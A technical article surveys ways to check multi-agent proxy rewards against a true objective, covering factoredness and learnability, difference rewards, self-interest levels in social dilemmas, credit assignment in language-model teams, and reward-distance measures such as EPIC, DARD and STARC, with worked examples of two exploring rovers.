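A designer who can compute the true objective, G, in a simulator can test each agent's reward against it before training begins. The designer changes one agent's behaviour, holds the others fixed, and checks whether that agent's reward and G move in the same direction. Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, made this into a systematic test with two measurements. Factoredness is the degree to which the agent's reward and G move in the same direction, and learnability is how far the reward depends on the agent's own actions compared with everyone else's.

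Let z be a state of the whole system and gᵢ the reward of agent i. For factoredness, each alternative state z′ differs from z only in agent i's part:

factoredness of gᵢ at z = share of alternatives z′ for which [gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] > 0

The product is positive when the reward and G both rise or both fall. Under this formula, even G itself can get less than a perfect score as a reward, because a change that leaves G unchanged gives a product of zero. An older version by Wolpert and Tumer compares the signs of the two differences, so a change that affects neither counts as agreement. That version makes more sense where ties are common.

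For learnability, z′ may differ from z in every agent's part:

learnability of gᵢ at z = average over z′ of |change in gᵢ if only agent i switches to z′| ÷ |change in gᵢ if all the other agents switch to z′|

Learnability is the ratio of the signal an agent gets about its own choices to the noise from the other agents. It is infinite when the agent's reward doesn't depend on the other agents.

In the two-site example, the obvious alternative to the site-value proxy is a difference reward, which is G with the rover minus G without it.

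| Rover goes to | Partner goes to | Rover's site-value proxy | Rover's difference reward | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | A | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| A | B | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| B | B | 6 | 0 | 6 |

When a rover moves from A to B, its proxy and G change in opposite directions if the partner is at A and in the same direction if the partner is at B. The proxy's factoredness, averaged over the partner's position, is therefore 1/2. The difference reward rises by 6 if the partner is at A and falls by 10 if the partner is at B, as G does, so its factoredness is 1. Under the difference reward, two rovers at A each receive 0, and either can get 6 by moving to B. Both rovers at A is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the two arrangements with one rover at each site are equilibria.

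The proxy's factoredness averages 1/2, but it depends on how often the partner visits A. If the partner visits A with probability q, factoredness is 1 − q, which falls towards 0 as the partner learns. At the only equilibrium under the proxy, every change a rover could make moves its reward and G in opposite directions. A designer who samples states from random play would measure 1/2 and might think the proxy agrees with G half the time.

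Factoredness also ignores the size of changes, since it counts only whether the reward and G move in the same direction. At q = 0.55 the proxy disagrees with G more often than it agrees, yet a rover that picks A over B still raises the average G by 1.2, because G rises more when the partner is at B than it falls when the partner is at A. A more worrying case is a reward that agrees with G on 99 changes in 100 but could lead the agent to cause a disastrous drop in G on the other one. The size of each change in G is worth recording beside its sign, and doing so takes no extra work.

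### Rewards that rise exactly when the true objective does

Both measurements grew out of Wolpert and Tumer's work on "collective intelligence", their term for large groups of learning agents with little or no central control and a single measure of success for the whole group. They proved that a reward is fully factored if and only if, for any fixed state of the rest of the system, it is an increasing function of G. One way to meet this condition is to subtract from G a term the agent cannot influence, as the difference reward does. Wolpert and Tumer called that reward the "wonderful life utility".

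The subtraction doesn't change factoredness. It is meant to improve learnability by cancelling the parts of G that have nothing to do with the agent. With only two rovers there is little to cancel, and G and the difference reward have the same learnability, about 1.07 when averaged over the four positions. Suppose instead that there are 50 separate copies of the two-site problem and G is summed over all of them. A rover that switches sites changes G by 6 or 10, but if the other 99 rovers all choose again at random, G typically shifts by about 34, which obscures the rover's own effect. The difference reward still depends only on the rover and its one partner.

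An agent's reward cannot, in general, have both full factoredness and infinite learnability. Suppose two agents each pick a number, x and y, and G is x times y. An infinitely learnable reward for the first agent depends only on x, so it ranks that agent's choices in one fixed order, but the order under G reverses whenever y changes sign. Wolpert and Tumer accept a compromise and advise putting increasing weight on factoredness as the agents approach an equilibrium, so that they do not settle on the wrong choices.

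A designer might instead divide G among the agents, so that their rewards add up to it. An agent that changes its behaviour to raise its own reward can still lower G, because the others may lose more than it gains. G is certain to rise if every agent does better, but this division doesn't ensure that they all will. Wolpert and Tumer tested this with a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur about when to visit a bar that may be crowded.

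In their version, each week 168 agents each pick one of seven nights. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, and G is the sum of these values over the seven nights. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night, which gives a G of about 13.2. They compared three rewards: an equal share of the value of the agent's own night, G itself, and the difference reward.

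Suppose the agents have reached the best arrangement, and one of the 132 agents on the crowded night considers moving to a night with six visitors. With an equal-share reward, its reward would rise from almost nothing to 0.31, so it moves, although the value of the night it joins falls from 2.21 to 2.18. Others follow, and the process can stop when every night has 24 visitors, where no agent gains by switching and G is only about 3.1. With the difference reward, the agent would get −0.03 for moving and roughly zero for staying, so it stays.

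The simulation results, averaged over 50 runs, were what this arithmetic suggests. Agents on equal shares did very badly and got worse as they learned. Agents rewarded with G and agents on the difference reward both reached the best outcome, but learning with G took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. In a variant where only one night counted, G took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. The difference reward was also easier to compute, since each agent needed only the attendance on the night it had picked.

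The difference reward removes an agent from the calculation without working out how the other agents would have behaved in its absence. This saves computation, but it can reward the wrong action if the other agents react. Suppose two followers always copy a leader. Together, the three are worth 1 on night 1 and 0 on night 0, so the leader should pick night 1. To calculate the leader's reward for night 1, the designer sets the leader's entry to 0 and leaves the followers' entries at 1. This combination can never occur, but the formula for G still assigns it a value. If that value is 2, the leader's reward is 1 − 2 = −1 for night 1 and 0 for night 0, so it learns to pick night 0.

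Wolpert and Tumer chose values of this kind so that agents pursuing their difference rewards would drive G to its minimum. The problem can be fixed by removing the followers along with the leader when calculating the leader's difference reward. A designer who doesn't know who follows whom can still find the problem with a factoredness check if the check lets the followers respond. It would show that moving the leader from night 0 to night 1 raises G by 1 but lowers the leader's reward by 1.

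### Maps of four rewards for thirty rovers

The bar problem is small enough for a designer to try every reward. Agogino and Tumer wanted a test for problems where training is slow, and tried one on simulated rovers. *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains* (2005), their earlier conference paper, describes the set-up. Thirty rovers start near the centre of a plane measuring 115 by 100 units and have 15 steps to observe points of interest. An observation is worth the point's value divided by the squared distance to it, with distances under 5 units counted as 5. G counts only the closest observation of each point, so a rover that arrives beside another adds almost nothing.

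Each rover has eight sensors. Two cover each quarter of its surroundings, one responding to points of interest and the other to rovers. A small neural network turns the readings into a movement of up to about 10 units, and the simulator adds 10% noise. The search changes the network's weights at random and tends to keep changes that raise the rover's reward.

One environment was static, with 15 points worth 3 each to the left and a single point worth 10 to the right. In the other, 100 points of equal value appeared in new random positions every episode, so the rovers had to learn a general way of responding to their sensors. The table lists the four candidate rewards and what the maps showed for each in the static environment.

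| Reward | What the rover receives | Factoredness | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | G | Full | Low in general, sufficient close to points of interest |
| Local | The value of its own observations, as if it were alone | Low, with areas where it opposes G more often than not | Infinite |
| Difference | G minus G without the rover | Full | Usually better than the team reward |
| Partial difference | The difference reward, computed from limited information about other rovers | Much higher than the local reward | Higher than the full difference reward |

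The local reward corresponds to the site-value proxy in the two-site example. The partial difference reward is a practical compromise, because the full difference reward requires each rover to have the locations of all the others.

To draw a map, Agogino and Tumer recorded the states that rovers visited while acting at random. At each state they sampled alternatives and calculated factoredness and learnability. They then plotted each state by how close the rover was to points of interest on the horizontal axis and to other rovers on the vertical axis. They divided the plot into squares and averaged the values within each. A plus sign marks a square where the reward agrees with G more often than chance, and a minus sign marks one where it agrees less often. The axes come from the rover's sensors rather than the terrain, so the method also works on problems without terrain, as long as the designer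 can find informative axes.

The maps imply that rovers would quickly learn the wrong behavior from the local reward, and that the team reward would give most rovers too weak a signal. The partial difference reward looked promising because its signal was clearer and it lost only a little factoredness.

Training confirmed this. In the static environment, rovers trained on the local reward learned fast but settled on poor solutions, while the partial difference reward did best, ahead of the fully factored rewards. In the changing environment, the performance of rovers trained on the local reward declined as they learned. This is a clear case of divergence, and a short trial would have understated it. Agogino and Tumer found that, in the changing environment, using the maps to find a good reward was about a hundred times faster than using full simulations.

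The maps ranked a handful of rewards usefully, but only in one family of simulated worlds. A person still has to read them, because no formula combines the two measurements into a single score. The success of the partial difference reward shows that one cannot simply choose the most factored candidate. The reliance on random actions is another weakness. Agogino and Tumer acknowledge that states recorded during learning could give different maps, but report little difference for the rovers in a preliminary analysis. In the two-site example, however, the choice of states makes the difference between 1/2 and 0.

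The check can also catch plain mistakes. In the conference paper, Agogino and Tumer simplify the difference reward to the full value of every observation for which the rover is the closest, without subtracting what the next-closest rover would have contributed. Suppose one point is worth 10 and already has another rover 5.5 units away, while a second point is worth 3 and has no rover near it. A rover that can get within 5 units of either would earn 0.40 at the first point and 0.12 at the second under the simplified formula. But going to the first point raises G by only 0.07, while going to the second raises it by nearly 0.12. A designer who assumed the simplified version was fully factored would be wrong, and sampling a few hundred changes would probably reveal the error.

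### What a perfect score leaves open

A factoredness of 1 shows that an agent's reward moves with the G used in the test, but that G may differ from the true objective. Suppose a second visit to A is really worth 8 rather than 0, because it confirms the first rover's measurements. Sending both rovers to A then produces 18, more than the 16 from splitting them. Against this corrected G, the site-value proxy has a factoredness of 1 and the old difference reward has 1/2, reversing the original results. The designer could not have discovered the error from the original test. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), which studies agents that improve separate parts of a shared solution, says that its own guarantees are limited in the same way. They cover the objective as specified and not any requirement that its evaluation omits.

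The check also changes one agent at a time, so it can miss better outcomes that require agents to change together. Suppose two agents each go left or right, and G is 4 if both go left, 10 if both go right and 0 otherwise. If each agent's reward is G, factoredness is 1 everywhere. Both going left is still an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone lowers G from 4 to 0. Any other fully factored reward would have the same problem, because it must also fall when one agent's switch lowers G. *Local Work, Global Progress* gives a similar case in which neither agent can improve the outcome alone, although a better joint outcome exists. Finding such outcomes requires testing joint changes, which takes more tests.

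*Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) states that an equilibrium of a factored system is a local maximum of G or, more precisely, a critical point, where G is momentarily flat. Its abstract overstates this by saying that rewards of this type align the equilibrium with the optimum of G. The rovers have an equilibrium that is a critical point but not a peak. If each goes to A with probability 0.625, neither can raise its average difference reward by changing, and the average G is 12.25. But G rises if one rover becomes more likely to go to A and the other more likely to go to B.

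If a developer deploys two copies of a single policy that choose independently and cannot tell themselves apart, both must go to A with the same probability, and the highest average G they can reach is 12.25. This falls short of 16 even though the reward is fully factored, and even if the training is flawless. The copies need something to tell them apart, such as different numbers or starting places.

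The difference reward can slow agents' move away from the best equilibrium without stopping it. In *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby and Tumer (2015) model agents whose actions become more common in proportion when they earn more than average. They prove that if the best equilibrium's action currently earns less than average, agents are more likely to choose it after an update based on the difference reward than after one based on G. For example, suppose each agent in the left-right game goes right with probability 0.2. One update based on G lowers this to 0.135, while one based on the difference reward lowers it to 0.181, consistent with the theorem.

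The difference reward in this model equals G's payoff plus the same positive constant for every action. The constant slows all movement, including movement towards the better equilibrium when the agents are already heading there. In the left-right game, agents who start with the same probability of going right end up going right only if that probability is above 2/7, with either reward. Slower movement may give exploration more time to find the better outcome, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

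Adding difference rewards together can also mislead designers, because the sum may not equal the team's reward. Two rovers at A each have a difference reward of 0 while G is 10, because each makes the other redundant. When agents complement one another, the sum is too high. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example with three agents whose difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which total 15, while the team earned 14. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do add up to the team's total. They average an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. This takes up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ evaluations per agent for a team of n, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample of orders.

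### How much self-interest a system can tolerate

Factoredness describes a reward one change at a time, but a newer measure covers a whole game. It measures how much the agents would have to value one another's rewards before they cooperated. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) introduced it for games simple enough to solve on paper, and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) extended it to games where agents have to learn how to play.

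Each of n agents keeps a proportion s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

new reward of agent i = s × (its own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

At s = 1 every agent is selfish. At s = 1/n every agent receives an equal share of the total reward, so they all have the same objective. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. When it is high, a little reward sharing is enough to make cooperation worthwhile for every agent. A low level means the agents have strong incentives to act against the group.

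Suppose a public fund doubles whatever its n players pay in and divides the result equally, and each player keeps a fraction s of their own reward and shares the rest. Paying in a dollar then costs a player s dollars and returns 2/n, so a player gains by contributing as long as s is below 2/n. Four players can each keep up to half of their reward, but twenty can keep only a tenth. Not all dilemmas get harder as players are added, and *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* shows that games that look alike can differ greatly, depending on how the agents affect one another.

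No formula gives the level for learned agents, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training. They first trained selfish agents, starting with one and adding more until the environment was full. Then they lowered s in steps and looked for the largest value at which total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had seen. They started with selfish agents to make the test hard, since agents that have already learned to exploit one another must unlearn that behavior.

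In Commons Harvest, up to seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties, and not at all once it is bare. Groups of two to four selfish agents managed the patches well in all five training runs. Groups of five to seven stripped the patches, and total reward collapsed. A designer who tested four agents and released seven would have had no warning of this collapse. When Willis and colleagues had the seven agents share rewards, the average total reward was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so they placed the self-interest level between those two values.

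In Clean Up, seven agents must spend time cleaning a river before apples will grow, and the estimate was between 0.25 and 0.29. This estimate is less certain because the total at 0.29 was lower than at 0.25 with a p-value of 0.06, and Willis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1. The more usual threshold of 0.05 would have moved the estimate up a step. With sharing, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, which makes sense for the group but can't be explained by that agent's own harvest.

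In the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards unexpectedly did not raise the total, even though the design appears to tempt its five agents to eat mushrooms that benefit only themselves. Eating a mushroom makes more of its kind grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating the kind that benefits everybody. When training did not gradually increase the number of agents, they did not learn this and earned low rewards. The cause was poor learning, so a designer who blamed a conflict of interest would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

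One reason not to use the self-interest level as a test of proxies is that it treats the sum of the agents' own rewards as the good of the group. For the two rovers, that sum is highest when both are at A, so sharing rewards gives neither a reason to leave. By this measure the rovers have no conflict to resolve, even though G is well below its best value. The measure can detect rewards that set agents against one another, but it can't detect rewards that jointly favor the wrong outcome. To find those, a designer has to compare the rewards with G.

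### Factoredness in teams of language models

Several recent training methods for teams of language models rely on some version of factoredness, though not always under that name. *Optimas* (2025) trains systems made of several components, such as a model that writes a search query and another that answers from the results. It gives each component a learned local reward and calls that reward aligned if it ranks any two of the component's outputs in the same order as the final results they lead to. To estimate the final result, *Optimas* runs the rest of the system on each candidate output several times and averages the scores. This avoids the trouble with leaders and followers, because the later components respond to each candidate output. The comparison holds only for the current versions of the other components, so *Optimas* keeps adapting the local rewards as the system changes.

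*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) takes its theory from Wolpert and Tumer. It starts from the "aristocrat utility", a variant of the difference reward that subtracts the average G the agent would have obtained by choosing its action again from its own policy. Tumer and Agogino had pointed out that this utility is circular, because the reward depends on the agent's policy, which changes in response to the reward. *COSAC* adapts it to models that act in a fixed order, each reading what the earlier ones wrote. An agent's credit is the team's expected result after its action minus the expected result just before it, accounting for how later agents respond.

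This credit is sound in principle, but running the whole team again for every alternative would take many extra runs. COSAC instead fits a model of the team's result, which in its basic form is a sum of separate contributions from each agent. This can go wrong, as in the two-site example. Under random play, G averages 13 when a given rover is at A and 11 when it is at B, so the fitted model credits A with about 2 more than B, wherever the partner is. That credit has a factoredness of 1/2, the same as the site-value proxy. Deshmukh and colleagues show that the error from the fitted model vanishes when the model fits exactly, and they add terms for pairs of agents, which would be enough for the rovers.

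In a test problem with 16 agents, the error in each agent's credit was 30 times smaller than with a method that gives every agent the shared reward. In training for Python programming, regret was 61% lower than with that shared-reward method, and on science questions it was 17% lower than with the best comparable alternative. These figures measure how well the team learned to raise the specified reward, not whether that reward was the right one.

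Marginal credit can also serve as a diagnostic after training. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) labels a subagent useful if its contribution to the result is positive and harmful if it is negative. Its training method raised the useful share from 11.03% to 12.96% and reduced the share of harmful calls from 5.48% to 4.40%. If the two percentages have a common base, more than four-fifths of the subagents made no measurable difference. They were not necessarily idle. For example, each of two rovers at A has a marginal contribution of zero because the other is enough, but a designer who removed both for that reason would lose 10.

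Other methods assume agreement with G. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) learns a local reward for each agent from a teacher's preferences, and assumes that improving any agent's local reward never reduces the global return. The site-value proxy violates this assumption whenever the partner is at A. A designer who can compute G could estimate how often the assumption fails before relying on it in training, by sampling changes and comparing the signs of their effects on the local reward and on G.

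## Comparing competing proxies before any agent is trained

A designer with several candidate proxies can train agents on each and measure G for the results. This is slow, and a bad result may come from either the reward or failed training. A good result can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who ranks three destinations and a learned reward that swaps the second and third. An agent trained on that reward goes to the user's first choice, but if that destination becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to the user's last choice. The paper proposes measuring the distance between two reward functions directly, without training an agent.

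### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues named their measure Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It ignores positive scaling and potential-based shaping, two kinds of difference that don't affect which policies are best.

It starts by removing any shaping. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the standardised reward is:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

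The average is over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently at random. Suppose shaping raises the potential of s by 5. The reward for leaving s then falls by 5. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which also falls by 5, so the change cancels. A higher potential at s′ cancels in the same way through the term γR(s′, A, S′), and the last term removes any constant.

The designer then samples transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution", calculates both standardised rewards for each, and finds their correlation ρ. The distance is:

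D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and opposite rewards 1.

In the two-site example, an episode lasts one step, so there is no shaping to remove and only the correlation matters. The table compares G with three rewards for the first rover. The split-value proxy divides a site's value equally between the rovers that visit it. All four joint choices are equally likely. AB means the first rover is at A and its partner is at B.

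| First rover's reward | AA | AB | BA | BB | Correlation with G | Distance from G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G itself | 10 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Site value | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Split value | 5 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.24 |

The site value has an average of 8 and deviations of 2, 2, −2 and −2, while G has an average of 12 and deviations of −2, 4, 4 and −6. The products of these deviations sum to −4 + 8 − 8 + 12 = 8, so the covariance is 8/4 = 2. The standard deviations are 2 and 4.24, so ρ = 2/8.49 = 0.236 and D = √(0.764/2) = 0.62. For the split value, the covariance is 9 and the standard deviations are 2.55 and 4.24, so ρ = 0.832 and D = 0.29. For the difference reward, the covariance is 16 and both standard deviations are 4.24, so ρ = 16/18 = 0.889 and D = 0.24.

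The distances identify the bad proxy. When B is worth 6, using the site value as the reward sends both rovers to A, while either of the other two rewards makes them split up.

### What a small distance guarantees

For a single decision-maker, Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on the regret from training on reward R₂ when the designer wants R₁:

regret under R₁ ≤ 16 × K × ‖R₁‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R₁‖ is the overall size of the reward, and K is large when the two optimal policies often make transitions that the sample rarely includes. If every reward is +1 or −1, γ is 0.9, K is 10 and D is 0.02, the limit is 32, even though regret cannot exceed 20. The theorem is mostly useful for showing that regret goes to 0 as the distance does.

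In one experiment by Gleave and colleagues, an agent had to go round a wall to reach a goal. They used four methods to learn rewards from simulated feedback, and added a reward called Mirage, designed to make distance measures give misleading results. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. They measured distances on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two, then trained agents. Returns closer to zero are better.

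| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
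| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward went with good performance, even in a maze with the wall in a new place. Mirage had a smaller distance than any of them when measured on coverage from a random policy or an expert, but agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst of the four. Neither policy went near the remote spot where Mirage differs from the true reward. A mixture of the two did, because the expert actions got it round the wall and the random actions then led it away from the goal.

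Comparing proxies on random behavior can be misleading when there are many agents, because random choices may almost never produce the joint behavior that training does. If thirty rovers each choose between sites A and B at random, all thirty go to A in about one in a billion episodes, but training them on site value sends them all there every time.

The distance also helps when G takes a lot of computation to evaluate. Because EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, a designer can do that computation once to build a stand-in within, say, 0.02 of G, then compare each proxy with the stand-in. Any proxy within 0.05 of the stand-in is within 0.07 of G.

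### Corrections for implausible transitions

EPIC's first step draws S and S′ independently, so it computes rewards for moves that cannot happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. A handwritten formula gives some answer for these moves, but a reward model learned from data was not trained on anything like them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduced DARD, which replaces the independent draws with next states from a model of the environment.

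Wulfe and colleagues ran one test with an agent that steers between bouncing balls. They used a reward that was correct for every possible move and random for impossible ones. EPIC measured its distance from the true reward as 0.64 and DARD as 0.00, and agents trained on it did well. In a second test, with a robot arm, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward (0.165) than one learned from labels (0.182), although agents trained on them scored 33 and 82 respectively. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the label reward. The gap between those distances gives little indication of how much worse the preference reward was, so DARD is better for ranking rewards than for predicting losses. Wulfe and colleagues also warn that DARD is sensitive to noise when all nearby moves have similar rewards.

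In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) introduced SRRD, a measure with extra correction terms for samples that leave out most transitions. A 10-by-10 grid, for example, has at least 10,000 pairs of starting and ending cells, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of these moves. They proved that SRRD's upper bound on the error left by shaping is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's, assuming the sample includes nearly all the moves that follow naturally from the sampled states.

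*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection to EPIC. EPIC's bound on regret grows with the size of the reward, which can be far larger than the difference between the best and worst policies. A loss that is small relative to the reward can therefore equal that whole difference. STARC distances also ignore changes that move reward between possible next states without altering its average, and they bound regret as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. This bound applies to any change of policy that the proxy favours. There is also a lower bound, so a large STARC distance means that some change the proxy favours does substantial harm.

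Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. In a larger, continuous environment, the STARC estimates were in the right order but had the wrong magnitudes. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90 out of a maximum of 2. The theorem can't give a designer a meaningful guarantee from that estimate. Nyanhongo and colleagues also note that STARC needs estimates of how good each state is, which can take about as much work as the training it is meant to avoid.

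Values from different measures are not interchangeable. Uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart under EPIC, while *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts almost all pairs of rewards close to 0.5 apart under its version of STARC.

### What goes wrong with several agents

All these guarantees assume one decision-maker in an environment whose rules stay fixed. But the first rover's environment includes its partner, which is also learning. As the partner comes to prefer A, the correlation between the site value and G falls, so the distance rises. When each rover visits A 90% of the time, as they might late in training, the distance is 0.88, compared with 0.62 under random play. The designer therefore needs to sample the behaviour that training will produce, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. DARD has the same problem, because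 it needs a transition model that still holds after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues describe their bouncing balls as a setting with multiple interacting agents, but the balls don't learn.

Distance can also rank proxies wrongly. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, treats a reward model as better if its distance from the true reward is lower. But a contrived proxy can have a lower distance and still lead to a worse outcome. Suppose it gives a rover 13 if both rovers are at A, 16 if it is alone at A, 12.9 if it is alone at B and 6 if both are at B. Its distance from G under random play is 0.26, smaller than the split value's 0.29. But A is always the better choice under this proxy, so both rovers go there and G is 10, whereas the split value leads to a G of 16.

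The correlation ranks the proxies wrongly partly because it includes amounts the rover can't influence. G minus the difference reward is what the partner would have collected alone, and this amount accounts for the difference reward's entire distance of 0.24. A designer can remove such amounts by subtracting, for each choice the partner might make, the rover's average reward over its own choices. The distances then become 0.62 for the site value, 0.27 for the contrived proxy, 0.20 for the split value and 0 for the difference reward, which is the right order. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) uses this idea to define a distance between whole games. That distance ignores the scale of each player's payoffs and any amount that depends only on the other players' choices, because neither affects the equilibria.

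Even so, two games with the same equilibria can share bad ones. In the left-right game, rewarding each agent with G itself gives a distance of 0, but the agents can still settle on both going left, which has a regret of 6. EPIC's bound on regret shrinks to 0 along with the distance, so no bound of that form can hold for every equilibrium of every game.

Skalse and colleagues named the multi-agent setting as future work for STARC in 2023, and nobody appears to have published a version of either regret bound for games. The nearest results concern the equilibrium gap, the most any agent could gain by changing its policy alone. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a gap of this kind as the objective for inferring rewards from agents' behaviour. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) proves that policies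 with a gap of at most α in an estimated game have a gap of at most α + 2η in the real one, if the estimates of each agent's returns are off by at most η. Neither result limits the loss on G. For example, two rovers at A under the site-value proxy have a gap of 0 but a regret of 6.

A designer who trains one central controller for all the agents can still use EPIC, with the team's total proxy as the reward. Under random play, the EPIC distance from G is 0.58 for the total site value and 0.17 for the total difference reward, while the total split value equals G. That equality doesn't show how rovers would behave if each pursued its own share. If B were worth less than 5, both rovers would go to A, even though the total split value would still equal G.

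### Disagreement as a warning when G is unknown

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, point out that learned rewards are most useful when nobody has the true reward to compare them with. In that case, EPIC can group similar rewards but can't show whether any of them is correct. Jenner and Gleave suggest inspecting the rewards directly, using a program that finds and displays the simplest reward that differs from a learned one only by shaping. On small grids, it turned heavily shaped rewards back into close matches of the simple originals. Rewards learned from preferences stayed noisy, which suggests that the noise was real error rather than shaping.

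A cluster of similar rewards is still some evidence that those rewards are right. Gleave and colleagues argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at a similar answer. In the two-site example, the split value and the difference reward are 0.19 apart, while the site value, which is the bad proxy, is 0.45 from one and 0.62 from the other. But a designer might have started with the site value, the site value less fuel costs, and the site value plus a small bonus for speed. If the fuel costs and bonus were small, these three would form a tight cluster, and all of them would send both rovers to A.

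It is often more useful to look for behaviour on which two proxies disagree. If one proxy ranks joint policy X above Y and another ranks Y above X, at least one of them is wrong, unless X and Y are equally good. For example, the total site value is 20 when both rovers go to A and 16 when they split up, while the total split value is 10 and 16. Measuring G for those two outcomes shows which proxy ranks them correctly. In a larger system, the designer could train a joint policy to score as high as possible on one proxy and as low as possible on the other, then spend the human evaluation budget on judging its behaviour. This search misses any outcome that both proxies overrate.

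*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applies the same thinking to a single proxy. It treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward, which the designer gave with certain environments in mind, and advises caution wherever the possible true rewards disagree. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, write the central assumption as follows:

probability of choosing a proxy ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces)

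A higher β means a more reliable designer. With β = 0.5 and a single rover, a designer would be e² (about 7.4) times as likely to choose a proxy that sends the rover to A as one that sends it to B. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

Suppose the designer wrote the site-value proxy for one rover, and the true reward might count repeat visits in full or not at all. A lone rover never makes a repeat visit, so the proxy provides no evidence about which is correct. With two rovers, sending them to different sites is worth 16 in either case, while sending both to A is worth 20 if repeat visits count in full and 10 if they don't count. A planner that maximizes the worst-case reward sends them to different sites. A planner that maximizes the expected reward does the same, unless it assigns a probability above 0.6 to repeat visits counting in full.

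This would catch a failure that no test with one rover could reveal, but only because someone listed the right candidate. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) accepts any set of candidates over which Bayesian inference is feasible, so the designer must choose the set. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes asking the user about the uncertain states. For the rovers, this would take one question about the value of a second visit.

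Ratner and colleagues had people write a separate proxy for each environment, then combined the proxies as evidence about the true reward. In their main studies, which included 30 people working on grid worlds, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and led to 69.8% less regret in new ones. The benefit was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. A designer of a multi-agent system could write one proxy for a lone rover and another for a pair, though Ratner and colleagues didn't test that. Their method assumes that, given the true reward, the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent. A designer who never thinks about crowding would make the same mistake in every environment, and each repetition would be counted as independent evidence.

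### Training against the worst plausible reward

A designer who has one proxy and no list of candidates can use the method of Liu and colleagues, which trains against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation r. Let g be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations, and let χ² measure the departure from the base policy, as in Laidlaw's penalty. The guarantee is:

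gain in true reward ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Subtracting g² makes the bound tighter than Laidlaw's because it removes the part of the departure from the base policy that is a shift towards higher proxy scores. The correlation already determines that part's effect on the true reward, so only the rest can reduce the true reward by an unknown amount.

In the two-site example, if the rovers choose independently and each goes to A with the same probability, this bound equals the actual average G for every probability from 0.5 to 1, because G happens to be the worst reward that fits the correlation. Rovers trained this way would settle on going to A with probability 0.625. They wouldn't learn to split up, since a reliable split has the same total proxy as the base policy. The bound for a reliable split is only 8, while its actual average G is 16.

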